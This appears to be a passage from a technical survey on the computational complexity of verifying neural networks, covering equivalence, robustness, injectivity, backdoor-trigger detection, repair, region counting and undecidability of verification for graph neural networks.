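Exact equality is easier to check than equality within a tolerance because every bend in the difference between the two networks' outputs must vanish separately. With a tolerance, bends can remain, and the answer depends on how they add up across exponentially many regions.

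### Networks without coincidences

Different weights can give the same function. For example, the function does not change if we reorder the nodes of a hidden layer, or if we multiply a node's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes all the other possibilities for networks with two hidden layers, provided that the first hidden layer has no more nodes than there are inputs and the weights are generic. Generic weights form an open and dense set, which excludes coincidences such as exact cancellations.

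One of these possibilities arises when the second layer hides where a first-layer node switches. The networks

- max(0, max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) − 1)
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − max(0, x₂))

compute the same function, although one has a node that switches at x₁ = 0 and the other at x₁ = 1. The second layer outputs 0 whenever x₁ is below 1, so the difference is invisible.

The full description gives a polynomial-time equivalence test for two generic networks of this shape. Usually, reordering and rescaling are the only changes to the weights that leave the network's function the same. If both hidden layers have ten nodes, the bound that Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove implies that this holds for at least 99% of the weight settings, measured by volume in a ball around 0.

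The hard instances above violate both assumptions. Their first hidden layer has more nodes than the network has inputs, and several of these nodes switch at the same hyperplane. For generic networks with a wider first layer, Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect exponential growth in the number of activation patterns to consider.

### Monotonicity, fairness and secret inputs

A counterexample to monotonicity is a pair of inputs x and x′ that differ only in coordinate i, where xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ but the output is lower at x′. Stating that no such pair exists takes two copies of the network and one block of universal quantifiers, so checking monotonicity is in coNP.

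To prove it coNP-hard, Wurm starts from the network that counts satisfied clauses. Subtracting m − 1 from its output, where m is the number of clauses, and applying a ReLU gives a network g with values from 0 to 1. If the formula is unsatisfiable, g is 0 everywhere. Otherwise it reaches 1 at every satisfying assignment. The reduction adds an input t between 0 and 1 and asks whether the network

max(0, g(z) − t)

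is monotone in t. If g is 0 everywhere, the output is always 0, so it never falls. If g(z) = c is positive for some z, the output falls from c at t = 0 to 0 at t = c.

For (X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ ¬X₂ ∨ ¬X₃), the input (1, 1, 0) satisfies the formula and gives g = 1, so raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 1 to 0. At (0.8, 0.6, 0.3), the clause count is 1.2, so g = 0.2 and the same change in t lowers the output from 0.2 to 0. Wurm notes that an earlier study of rules extracted from networks had shown that checking a more general kind of monotonicity is coNP-complete.

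Counterfactual fairness, in Wurm's formal version, requires the predicted class to stay the same when a protected attribute changes, for example from t to 1 − t. His reduction uses a network whose first output is always 1 and whose second is

2 − 2·max(0, g(z) + t − 1).

If g is 0 everywhere, the second output is always 2, so the network always predicts class 2. At a satisfying assignment, the second output is 2 for t = 0 but 0 for t = 1, so changing the attribute changes the class. Deciding fairness is therefore coNP-complete too.

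Non-interference divides the inputs into public and secret and requires that the output not depend on the secret ones. It reduces to checking whether two copies of the network are equivalent when they share the same public inputs but have separate secret inputs. This adds no layers, so non-interference can be checked in polynomial time for networks with one hidden layer. In general the problem is coNP-complete, even if all inputs are secret, since the network g is constant exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

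An existing equivalence checker can verify non-interference if someone writes software to duplicate the network. But Wurm considers the exact property too strict for trained models, since a network will fail it if the secret correlates with anything in the training data. Allowing the output to change by at most δ makes the property more realistic and keeps it in coNP.

### Global robustness and its practical cost

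A network is globally robust for given ε and δ if any two inputs that differ by at most ε in each coordinate give outputs that differ by at most δ. Requiring every such pair to have the same *class* would be unreasonable because, as *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* points out, almost any classifier that uses two classes fails near the boundary between them.

The same paper reduces global robustness to equivalence. It builds a network with inputs x and y that turns each yᵢ into a shift between −ε and ε, runs the original network on x and on the shifted x, and outputs the amount by which the results differ beyond δ. The original network is robust exactly when this output is always 0. The formula for the shift should be

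2ε·(max(0, yᵢ) − max(0, yᵢ − 1) − ½).

The printed version has ε instead of 2ε and therefore covers only half the range.

To show hardness, let ε be unlimited and δ = m − ½. The clause-counting network's smallest output is 0, and its largest is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 otherwise. The network is therefore globally robust exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so the problem is coNP-complete.

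Local and global robustness are in the same complexity class, but a global check can take far more work on the same network. In a small box around one input, few nodes may be able to switch. In the three-node network, no node can switch within 0.2 of (0.8, 0.3). If the inputs range from −1 to 1, all three nodes can switch, and comparing two runs involves six nodes and up to 64 activation patterns. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰ conceivable patterns, the square of the number for one copy. Complexity classes don't reflect this difference, because a polynomial-time reduction may double the size of an instance.

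Quick bounding methods also lose precision. On inputs between 0 and 1, the output of the three-node network ranges from 0 to 1. If two inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, their outputs differ by at most 0.1. A method that bounds the two runs separately can conclude only that the outputs differ by at most 1. A tighter bound requires tracking the differences between corresponding nodes.

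### Injectivity

Some generative models and methods for inverse problems need an injective network, one that never gives two different inputs the same output, because they must recover the input from the output.

A single ReLU layer with d inputs is injective if and only if the weight vectors of the active nodes span the d-dimensional space in every region. The hidden layer of the three-node network is not injective. If x₂ is positive and larger than x₁, only the second node is active, so the inputs (0, 2) and (1, 2) both give the output (0, 2, 0). Adding a node for max(0, x₂ − x₁) makes the layer injective, because every region then has two active nodes with independent weight vectors.

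In 2024, Froese and colleagues proved that deciding injectivity of one layer is coNP-complete. Their reduction turns each arc from i to j of a directed graph into a node max(0, xⱼ − xᵢ), with the last vertex's coordinate fixed at 0. The order of the coordinates determines which arcs are active. The active weight vectors span the space exactly when the active arcs, ignoring direction, connect all the vertices. So the layer is non-injective exactly when some order leaves the active arcs disconnected, and finding such an order is NP-hard.

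Their algorithm for layers with few inputs searches for a region where the active vectors do not span the space. It builds up a set of independent nodes that it assumes are active. If some input activates these nodes but no node outside their span, the search succeeds. Otherwise, every input that activates the chosen nodes also activates a node outside their span, and by Helly's theorem, d + 1 candidates for this further node are enough to cover all such inputs. Each choice adds a dimension to the span, so the search makes at most d choices in a row, which gives the factor (d + 1)ᵈ in its running time. For d = 5 inputs, this factor is 7,776, whereas the bound nᵈ on the number of regions is 10¹⁰ for a layer with n = 100 nodes.

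With more layers, injectivity is no longer fixed-parameter tractable under standard assumptions. In 2026, Froese and colleagues proved that deciding non-injectivity of ℓ-layer networks is W[ℓ−2]-hard in the input dimension for ℓ ≥ 3. A short construction shows why. Take a network f with ℓ − 1 layers, add an input t, and output x together with

h = t − 2·max(0, t) + 2·max(0, t − f(x)).

If f(x) ≤ 0, h always increases with t, so x and h determine t. If f(x) = 1, h is 0 at both t = 0 and t = 2. The new network is therefore injective exactly when f is never positive.

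According to the 2024 paper, it is unclear whether injectivity of deep networks is in coNP. Wurm's lemma appears to show that it is, because injectivity can be stated with a single block of universal quantifiers: for all x and x′, if the outputs are equal, then so are the inputs.

### Surjectivity

A network with one output is surjective if it can produce every real number. Deciding surjectivity is in NP because it reduces to two positivity questions, even though the two quantifier blocks in the definition ("for every y there is an x") suggest the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

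Setting all biases to 0 gives a network φ₀ whose output differs from the original by at most a constant. If φ₀ is positive at some input v, scaling v up makes the original output grow without limit. If φ₀ is never positive, the original output has an upper bound. Likewise, the original output has a lower bound exactly when φ₀ is never negative. Since the output is continuous, the original network is surjective exactly when φ₀ takes both positive and negative values. The three-node network has no biases, and it outputs 1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (−1, −1), so it is surjective.

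For networks with one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues give a polynomial-time method that finds a point where φ₀ is nonzero or establishes that none exists. Surjectivity then depends only on whether φ₀ also takes the opposite sign somewhere, which makes the problem NP-complete. For ℓ-layer networks, surjectivity, like positivity, is W[ℓ−1]-hard when parameterized by the input dimension.

For networks with one input, positivity is NP-hard if the number of layers can grow, but surjectivity can be decided by evaluating φ₀(1) and φ₀(−1), because scaling gives all other values. Froese and colleagues prove that surjectivity is also NP-hard for networks with two inputs.

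No similar shortcut is known for networks with several outputs. The problem is in Π₂ᵖ by Wurm's lemma, and Froese and colleagues suspect that it is complete for that class.

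## Properties with alternating quantifiers, and counting

For a network with one output, surjectivity needs only one quantifier block, although its definition has two. Backdoor detection does not simplify in this way. A backdoored image classifier works normally except on images that carry a particular patch, the trigger, for which it predicts a class the attacker chose. Wurm proves that detecting triggers is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, one level above verification in the polynomial hierarchy.

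### One patch for every image

Suppose a network computes |x₁ − x₂| for inputs between 0 and 1 and labels an input "high" if the result is at least ½. An attacker controls x₁ and can set it to 0 or 1. Setting it to 1 gives "high" if x₂ ≤ ½, and setting it to 0 gives "high" if x₂ ≥ ½, so for every x₂ at least one setting works. But neither setting works for every x₂, so the network has no trigger for "high". The three-node network that computes the larger of its two inputs has a trigger, because setting x₁ to 1 makes its output 1 for every x₂.

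A robustness query can check one setting of x₁, because x₁ is then constant and only x₂ varies. Trigger detection also requires choosing the setting. A patch of 16 pixels with 256 grey levels has 2¹²⁸ possible settings, about 3 × 10³⁸.

In Wurm's definition, an instance consists of a ReLU network, a linear input specification, a set of patch coordinates, a finite alphabet of rational values and a target class. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of alphabet values to the patch coordinates makes the network predict the target class on every allowed input. Real attackers may not need a trigger that works on every input, since one that works on most images is already dangerous. The definition doesn't require normal behaviour without the patch, so a network that always predicts the target class counts as having a trigger.

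### Why trigger detection is Σ₂ᵖ-complete

A trigger has a short description because its values come from a finite alphabet. Checking whether a given trigger works is an ordinary verification problem, which is in coNP, so it adds only a "for all" quantifier after the "exists" over triggers. Trigger detection is therefore in Σ₂ᵖ.

Wurm proves hardness by reduction from a problem about formulas with m clauses whose variables form two groups, u and v. The problem is to decide whether some assignment to u makes the formula false for every assignment to v, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. In the reduction, the clause-counting network computes the score of class 1, and the score of class 2 is always m − ½. The patch consists of the inputs for u, the alphabet is {0, 1}, and the target is class 2.

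If no Boolean v satisfies all clauses under a given assignment to u, class 1 has a score of at most m − 1 even for non-Boolean values of v, so the assignment is a trigger. Otherwise, some v satisfies all clauses, and class 1 has the highest score, m.

The table shows the highest score that class 1 can reach by varying v, for two formulas with two clauses each. Class 2 scores 3/2.

| Formula | u = 0 | u = 1 | u = ½ |
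|---|---|---|---|
| (u ∨ v) ∧ (u ∨ ¬v) | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (u ∨ v) ∧ (¬u ∨ ¬v) | 2 | 2 | 1 |

With the alphabet {0, 1}, the first network has the trigger u = 0 and the second has none.

Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no polynomial-time algorithm can detect triggers in every instance by calling a robustness verifier, even if each call depends on earlier answers. Such an algorithm would place trigger detection, which is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with access to an NP solver. Because Δ₂ᵖ is closed under swapping yes and no answers, Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ would then coincide and the hierarchy would collapse.

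Exponentially many queries are enough, one for each possible trigger. If the patch size and the alphabet are fixed, the number of queries is constant. For example, a single pixel with 256 grey levels takes 256 queries. For larger patches, Wurm points to tools such as Neural Cleanse, which search heuristically for triggers and test each candidate.

### Real-valued triggers

The reduction fails if the trigger can take any real value. At u = ½, the network gives both u and ¬u the value 0, so the attacker can avoid choosing a truth value. In the second row of the table, class 1's best score therefore drops to 1, and u = ½ becomes a trigger even though the formula has no suitable Boolean assignment.

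Wurm shows that the real-valued problem is still in Σ₂ᵖ but leaves its hardness open. Adding a third class to the original reduction appears to prove hardness. The score of this class is m − ½ plus the distance of each patch input from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. Wurm's definition resolves ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, so class 2 can win only if every patch input is exactly 0 or 1. The reduction then works for real-valued triggers too, which makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

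The two versions can still give different answers for the same network. Some detection tools search for a trigger by gradient descent over real values, and Wurm suggests this may be why they sometimes report triggers that nobody planted. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary images, because a grey level of 127/255 is almost ½ and is a genuine trigger for the second network in the table if the alphabet contains all 256 levels.

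### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a different kind of hardness, which rests on cryptographic assumptions such as the hardness of certain lattice problems. An attacker can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model, and no efficient algorithm can detect it by querying the model. For some training methods based on random features, the attacker can hide a backdoor even from someone who sees the weights and the training data.

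Their theorem applies to backdoors planted in a particular way, while Wurm's is about the hardest instances among all networks. Wurm notes that neither result implies the other. Trigger detection could be Σ₂ᵖ-complete even if most real backdoors were easy to find, and the existence of undetectable backdoors does not determine the general problem's complexity class.

### Is every input vulnerable?

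Universal vulnerability reverses the order of the quantifiers. It holds if, for every allowed input, some change of size at most ε alters the predicted class. Attacking a sample of inputs can show this only for those inputs. Wurm places the problem in Π₂ᵖ and leaves its hardness open.

For changes of up to ε in each coordinate, a reduction using the clause-counting network seems to prove Π₂ᵖ-hardness. Let ε = ½, fix every v-coordinate at ½, and let the u-coordinates range from −½ to 3/2. Add a coordinate w that is 0 in every allowed input. The score of class 1 is the clause count plus 2m·w, and the score of class 2 is 2m − ½. Every allowed input then belongs to class 2, and an attacker who raises w to ½ still needs a clause count of at least m − ½ to change the class.

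The attacker can move each v-input to 0 or 1. A u-input at −½ stays at or below 0 after any permitted change, so it always counts as false, while one at 3/2 always counts as true. From any value in between, the attacker can reach at least one of the two truth values. Every input is therefore vulnerable exactly when, for each assignment to u, some assignment to v satisfies the formula. This holds for the second formula in the table but not for the first, whose network is robust at u = −½.

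### Smaller equivalent networks

A network is minimal if no network with fewer nodes computes the same function. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* proves that deciding minimality is in Π₂ᵖ for piecewise-linear activations. The complementary problem, deciding whether a smaller network computes the same function, is in Σ₂ᵖ because one can guess the smaller network and then check equivalence, and checking equivalence is in coNP. The paper leaves open whether minimality is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

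The upper bound requires the smaller network's weights to have polynomially many digits, a condition Wurm states in his 2026 paper. Nobody has shown that such weights always exist. The same condition applies to his Σ₂ᵖ bound for watermark removal, where an attacker wants a network of limited size that agrees with a stolen model on all allowed inputs but differs from it on at least one of the owner's secret test inputs.

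A network may not be minimal even if no hidden nodes can be deleted without changing the function it computes. For example, the network max(0, x) − max(0, −x) computes x, and deleting either or both of its hidden nodes changes the function, but a network without hidden nodes also computes x.

Finding the smallest equivalent network is NP-hard even when both networks have one hidden layer, a case in which equivalence is easy to check. The proof encodes positive integers a₁, …, aₙ and a target B as a function of one input, whose slope is −B far to the left and increases by aₖ at each point x = k. A network with one hidden layer needs at least one node per bend. The node for the bend at k can be aₖ·max(0, x − k), which is flat to the left of the bend, or aₖ·max(0, k − x), which has slope −aₖ there. So n hidden nodes suffice exactly when some of the aₖ add up to B, which is the Subset Sum problem.

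### Repair

Repair starts from a network that violates its specification. The problem is to decide whether changing at most k weights, within given limits, can make every allowed input give a permitted output. Wurm shows that this problem is in Σ₂ᵖ if each new weight must come from a finite grid, since one can guess the changes and then verify the result.

With continuous weights, repair has the form "there are weights such that for all inputs", followed by constraints. The constraints are polynomial because they multiply unknown weights by node values, as in verification with uncertain weights. This places the problem in ∃∀ℝ, the second level of the real hierarchy, which extends ∃ℝ by alternating quantifiers over real numbers. Wurm conjectures that both versions of repair are complete for their classes. Tools that search over continuous weights and then round them switch from the continuous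 version to the discrete one, and rounding can undo the repair.

Repair is easier if it can change all of the output layer's weights but no others, and the input region is bounded. The hidden values are then fixed for each input, so each input imposes linear constraints on the unknown weights. Only the corners of the regions on which the hidden values are linear need to be checked. If no repair exists, then by Helly's theorem some P + 1 of these constraints cannot all be satisfied, where P is the number of unknown weights. Those constraints are a short proof that no repair exists, so the problem is in coNP.

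### Counting linear regions

The class #P contains the counting versions of problems in NP, which ask how many certificates exist rather than whether one exists. Counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula is #P-complete. Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with access to such counts can solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including trigger detection.

The number of linear regions of a ReLU network depends on how a region is defined. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman compare six common definitions. For example, one three-node network that computes the larger of two inputs has six activation patterns, two of which occur only on the line x₂ = 0. Counting only the patterns that occur on a full-dimensional set gives four regions, and counting the linear pieces of the function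 gives two.

Counting regions is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer. It is already hard for networks that sum max(0, xᵢ − xⱼ) over the edges of a directed acyclic graph. The order of the coordinates determines which neurons are active, so each region corresponds to one way of choosing directions for the graph's edges without creating a cycle. Counting these orientations is #P-complete. A triangle has six, so its network has six regions.

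With three or more hidden layers, estimating the number of regions even very roughly is NP-hard under the four definitions based on the function's pieces. For a formula with n variables, the reduction builds a network that has one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least 2ⁿ + 1 otherwise, so an estimate good enough to tell these cases apart would decide satisfiability. With one hidden layer, it is unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count within a polynomial factor.

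Polynomial memory is enough to count the regions under three of the definitions. Another definition takes the number of regions to be the smallest number of convex pieces that fit together along whole faces. Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether any finite algorithm can compute this number for deep networks.

### Counting unsafe inputs

Over the real numbers, a network can have infinitely many unsafe inputs, so counting them requires a finite grid of inputs. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) assumes such a grid and defines the violation rate as the fraction of allowed grid points that are unsafe. In its example, two inputs range from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, which gives 101² = 10,201 points. Of these, 8,951 are unsafe, so the violation rate is 87.7%.

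"The #DNN-Verification Problem: Counting Unsafe Inputs for Deep Neural Networks" states that counting unsafe inputs is #P-complete, on the grounds that the 2017 reduction by Katz and colleagues matches each satisfying assignment with one violation. Sälzer and Lange found a flaw in that reduction that breaks the match on a grid that contains ½. Their corrected gadget restores the match on any grid that contains 0 and 1.

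Counting unsafe inputs is hard even without ReLU nodes. Let a network compute a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ for positive integers aᵢ, with every input 0 or 1, and call an input unsafe if the output is at most B. Finding an unsafe input is trivial when B ≥ 0, because the all-zeros input is unsafe. But the count for B minus the count for B − 1 is the number of subsets of the aᵢ that add up to exactly B, which is #P-hard to compute. For the numbers 3, 5 and 6, there are five unsafe inputs for B = 8 and four for B = 7, so exactly one subset adds up to 8.

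Measuring the volume of the unsafe set removes the need for a grid, but the problem is still hard. Dyer and Frieze proved in 1988 that computing the volume of a cube cut by a single linear inequality is #P-hard.

Marzari and colleagues' exact algorithm repeatedly halves the input box until a verifier shows that each part is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. It took more than three hours on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 nodes, and it did not finish within 24 hours on networks with five inputs.

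The randomised method CountingProVe cuts the box near the median of sampled violations, keeps one side at random, and repeats until an exact count is feasible. After s cuts, each unsafe input remains with probability 2⁻ˢ, so multiplying the remaining count by 2ˢ gives the right total on average, wherever the cuts were. The method then divides the estimate by 2^β, so by Markov's inequality a single run overestimates with probability at most 2^(−β). The smallest result of t runs is too high with probability at most 2^(−βt), which is below 1% for the paper's values, β = 0.02 and t = 350. Applying the method to safe inputs gives an upper bound on the violation rate.

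For one ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe bounded the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22% after four hours. Random sampling can do at least as well here. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 26,500 uniformly random inputs are enough to estimate any violation rate to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, regardless of the network's input dimension.

Sampling fails when violations are very rare, for the same reason that random testing is a poor check for equivalence. Approximating the violation rate within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, because it would reveal whether the rate is 0.

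## Graph neural networks for which verification is undecidable

An algorithm can decide reachability for an ordinary ReLU network by checking a finite list of activation patterns. This method does not work for a graph neural network (GNN), because its input graph can have any number of nodes. For several common kinds of GNN, no algorithm can decide reachability.

### Message passing

Each node of the input graph starts with a vector, its label. In a graph of a molecule, for example, the nodes are atoms and the labels can encode their chemical elements. A GNN updates all labels in rounds, called layers. In the layers described in *Lecture Notes on Verifying Graph Neural Networks* (Schwarzentruber, 2025), each node adds up its neighbours' vectors, then multiplies this sum by one weight matrix and its own vector by another. It adds the two results and a bias, and applies an activation function.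 Some GNNs take the mean or maximum of the neighbours' vectors instead of the sum, and some combine the result with the node's own vector using a larger feedforward network. All nodes use the same weights, so one GNN can process graphs of any size.

For example, suppose a graph has nodes A, B and C, with edges A–B and B–C, and each node's label is a single number. A layer with sum aggregation replaces a node's label x with max(0, s − x), where s is the sum of the labels of that node's neighbours.

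| Node | Label | Sum over neighbours | Mean | Maximum | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

After k layers, a node's label depends only on nodes at most k edges away. A readout removes this limit by adding up the labels of all nodes in the graph, which gives 3 + 0 + 4 = 7 here. Some GNNs use a readout only at the end, and others use one in every layer, so each node's update can depend on the whole graph.

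The theorems below concern graph neural networks that sum the labels of each node's neighbours. Summing makes it possible to count the neighbours. If every label has a 1 in the same position, the sum in that position is the number of neighbours, whereas the mean and the maximum are 1 however many neighbours there are.

### Reachability for graphs

A graph classifier gives one output for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic. A node classifier gives an output for one marked node, such as whether to recommend a person in a social network. The reachability problem for graph classifiers is to decide whether some graph meets the input specification and receives an output in the specified set. The problem for node classifiers is the same, except that the graph has a marked node. The input specification can restrict the labels, the number of neighbours or the shape of the graph, or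 it can allow every graph.

If the specification fixes the graph's nodes and edges and leaves only the labels open, the problem reduces to verifying an ordinary feedforward network that contains a copy of each layer's calculation for every node of the graph. The layer in the example becomes three ReLU nodes with eight activation patterns. On a graph with n nodes, it becomes n ReLU nodes with 2ⁿ patterns, and n can be arbitrarily large.

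### Tiles that spell the same word twice

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Fundamental Limits in Formal Verification of Message-Passing Neural Networks*, prove that reachability for graph classifiers is undecidable. Their theorem covers undirected graphs with real-valued labels, and GNNs that sum over neighbours, combine vectors with ReLU networks, and end with a readout. One layer before the readout is enough for undecidability. The input specification can allow every graph, and the output specification only has to require that a single output y equals 0.

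The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, an undecidable problem that Emil Post published in 1946. An instance is a list of tiles, each with an upper and a lower word. The question is whether some sequence of tiles, with repetitions allowed, spells the same word along the top and the bottom. For the tiles aab/aa, b/abb and ba/bb, the sequence 1, 3, 1, 2 spells aabbaaabb on both the top and the bottom. Solutions can be arbitrarily long, and a GNN's input can be large enough to contain any of them.

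The reduction represents a solution as a graph. One chain of nodes spells the upper word, one letter per node, and another chain spells the lower word. Edges between the two chains join letters in the same position. A third chain has one node per tile, each joined to the first letters of that tile's upper and lower words.

The labels contain the letters, the tile numbers and enough extra information for each node to check its surroundings in a single layer. For example, each label repeats the next few letters of the word, and nodes check these copies against their neighbours' labels. The labels also number the nodes of each chain 1, 2, 3 and so on. Every node inside a chain checks that its two neighbours' numbers add up to twice its own. A separate ring of nodes that all have the same number would pass this check, so the readout also compares the number of the chain's last node with the total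 number of nodes of that kind.

Each check is a ReLU formula that gives 0 if the condition holds and a positive number if it doesn't. For the condition x ≤ m, the formula is

max(0, x − m) − max(0, x − m − 1).

The readout sums the results from all nodes. None of these results is negative, so violations cannot cancel, and y = 0 exactly when the graph encodes a solution.

Sälzer and Lange use the same construction to prove that robustness is undecidable, adding a second output that is always 0. If the two outputs are the scores of two classes and a tie counts as a failure, then every graph belongs to class 1 exactly when the tiles have no solution.

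### Multiplying by counting edges

*Decidability of Graph Neural Networks via Logical Characterizations* (Benedikt, Lu and Tan, 2024) studies GNNs whose initial labels contain only 0s and 1s, which act as colours. The graphs are directed, and a node can add up the labels of its incoming and outgoing neighbours separately. The GNN accepts a node if the first entry of its final label is at least ½. The problem is to decide whether a given GNN accepts some node of some graph.

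The undecidability proofs start from Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in the natural numbers. No algorithm can do this for all such equations. Every such equation can be broken into simpler equations of the form w = 1, w = u + v and w = u·v, so a GNN only has to enforce these three kinds of equation.

A graph represents each variable's value by the number of nodes of one colour. For x = 2, y = 3 and z = 6, it has two X nodes, three Y nodes and six Z nodes. A readout can compare such numbers directly, which is enough for w = 1 and for sums. (Benedikt and colleagues encode sums with edges as well.) To enforce z = x·y, the GNN checks two conditions:

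- every X node has as many edges to Z nodes as there are Y nodes in the graph
- every Z node has exactly one incoming edge from an X node

By the first condition, the number of edges from X nodes to Z nodes is x·y. By the second, it is z.

The checks work even with the truncated ReLU τ(t) = min(1, max(0, t)), which never exceeds 1. For the first condition, let d be the number of edges from a node to Z nodes minus the number of Y nodes in the graph. A sum over outgoing neighbours gives the first number, and a readout gives the second. Three layers are enough:

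1. Each node computes p = τ(1 + d) and q = τ(1 − d). Since d is an integer, p + q is 2 if d = 0 and 1 otherwise.
2. Each node computes f = τ(c + 1 − p − q), where c is 1 for X nodes and 0 for all others. The result is 1 for X nodes that violate the condition and 0 for every other node.
3. A readout adds up f over all nodes, and each node outputs τ(1 − total).

The output is 1 if no node violates the condition and 0 otherwise, so the threshold of ½ separates the two cases. For the second condition, d is the number of incoming edges from X nodes minus 1, c marks the Z nodes, and the violations are added to the same total.

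In the example, both X nodes have three edges to Z nodes, so d = 0, p = q = 1 and f = 0. Removing one edge changes d to −1 at one X node, so p = 0, q = 1 and f = 1. The output then falls from 1 to 0 at every node.

If there are several equations, each has its own set of nodes, and a readout checks that every variable has the same value in all the sets. The GNN then accepts some node of some graph exactly when the equations have a solution. Because the output is the same at every node, it is also undecidable whether a GNN accepts every node of some graph. Equivalence, the question of whether two GNNs accept the same nodes, is undecidable too.

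### Multiplying without a readout

The truncated ReLU cannot store a count above 1, so the proof has to check each Z node's incoming edges separately. An ordinary ReLU can store the number of edges leaving each X node, and a readout can add up these numbers and compare the total with the number of Z nodes, so incoming edges are unnecessary. Benedikt and colleagues prove that verification is undecidable for ReLU GNNs with a readout even if nodes read only outgoing edges. They leave open the corresponding case for the truncated ReLU.

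They also prove undecidability for ReLU GNNs with no readout, provided that nodes can use edges in both directions. The following construction shows how such a GNN can multiply. The root node has edges to x X nodes, y Y nodes and z Z nodes, none of which has any other incoming edge. Each X node has y outgoing edges, and the Y and Z nodes have no outgoing edges.

1. Each node counts its outgoing neighbours, both in total and by colour. The root now stores the number y.
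2. Each X node reads y from the root through its incoming edge and checks that it has y outgoing neighbours. The Y and Z nodes check that they have none.
3. The root adds up its neighbours' counts of outgoing edges, which gives x·y, and compares the result with z. It also adds up the violations and accepts only if there are none.

For 2 × 3 = 6, the root has 11 neighbours, and the two X nodes have three further neighbours each, so 18 nodes are enough. Additional equations use additional colours around the same root.

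The construction needs an activation that can store y. It also needs both edge directions, because the root must send y to the X nodes and then receive their counts. Without a readout, the problem is decidable if the GNN uses the truncated ReLU or reads only outgoing edges.

Benedikt and colleagues state that their results for both edge directions also hold for undirected graphs. Sälzer and Lange had already noted that verifying node classifiers becomes undecidable if the input specification can require a node joined to all others, since that node can act as a readout. The later theorem shows that verification is undecidable even without this requirement when labels are 0 or 1 and the number of neighbours is unlimited.

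### What the proofs rely on

The table compares three of the constructions. All of them use sums over neighbours and place no bound on the size of the graph.

| Source problem | Activation | Readout | Neighbours per node | Initial labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post's correspondence problem | ReLU | Once, at the end | At most 4 | Unbounded integers |
| Hilbert's tenth problem | Truncated ReLU | In several layers | Unbounded | 0 or 1 |
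| Hilbert's tenth problem | ReLU | None | Unbounded | 0 or 1 |

Graph size and summation are the only features that appear in every row. In the ladder graph, a letter has at most four neighbours: two in its own chain, one on the other side of the ladder and one in the tile chain. Sälzer and Lange note that their theorem therefore also holds for graphs with at most four neighbours per node, but the labels must then contain arbitrarily large numbers. With 0-or-1 labels, the proofs instead get the numbers by counting nodes and edges, and need nodes with arbitrarily many neighbours.

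The proofs also rely on exact arithmetic, although the weights can be small. In 8-bit integer arithmetic with saturation, for example, any count above 127 becomes 127, so the comparison of x·y with z would accept many wrong products.

Allowing a small error in the output does not make the problem decidable. The truncated-ReLU GNN above always outputs exactly 0 or 1, so allowing an error of 0.4 does not change which graphs count as solutions. For sigmoid networks on bounded inputs, by contrast, allowing a small error was enough to avoid the open question about exponentials.

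### What remains possible

Running a GNN on one given graph takes polynomial time, so a proposed counterexample is easy to check. Verification is also decidable whenever the specification allows only finitely many arrangements of nodes and edges, because each arrangement gives an ordinary feedforward network. Sälzer and Lange observe that earlier work on the robustness of graph classifiers falls within this case, since it allows only a limited number of changes to a given graph. For example, adding or removing at most three edges in a 30-node graph gives 13,719,176 possible graphs, which an algorithm can check one by one.

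Even without a bound on graph size, an algorithm can search for a counterexample by going through all graphs in order of size and solving the feedforward problem for each. The search eventually finds a counterexample if one exists, but otherwise it never stops. No algorithm can take a GNN and a specification and compute a bound on the size of the smallest counterexample, because searching up to that bound would decide an undecidable problem.

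For the same reason, no proof system can provide a checkable proof for every safe GNN. If one did, an algorithm could decide safety by searching for a proof and a counterexample in parallel, since one of the two searches would always succeed.

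## Graph neural networks for which verification is decidable, and at what cost

Verification of graph neural networks (GNNs) can become decidable if we limit the number of neighbours per node, the activation function or the bit width of the numbers, but it usually takes more computation than verifying feedforward networks.

Most results below concern reachability for node classifiers, which the literature calls satisfiability. Verification is the complementary problem, so it is decidable in the same cases.

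### Few neighbours per node

In a local GNN, which has no readout, a node's output after L layers depends only on nodes at most L edges away. If every node has at most d neighbours, these nodes can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so verification is decidable. For d = 3 and L = 4, the neighbourhood contains at most 46 nodes. This argument fails for GNNs with a readout, and Sälzer and Lange's undecidability proof for graph classifiers holds even when each node has at most four neighbours.

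The neighbourhood grows exponentially with the number of layers. For d = 3 and L = 20, it can have more than three million nodes. A certificate that lists the neighbourhood and its activation pattern can therefore be exponentially long. This places the problem in NEXP (also written NEXPTIME), the counterpart of NP with exponentially long certificates. NEXP is known to be larger than NP, so NEXP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

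If the number of layers is fixed and d is written in unary, the neighbourhood has polynomial size, so reachability is in NP. Reachability is also in NP, even with a readout, if the instance includes a bound on the total number of nodes, written in unary.

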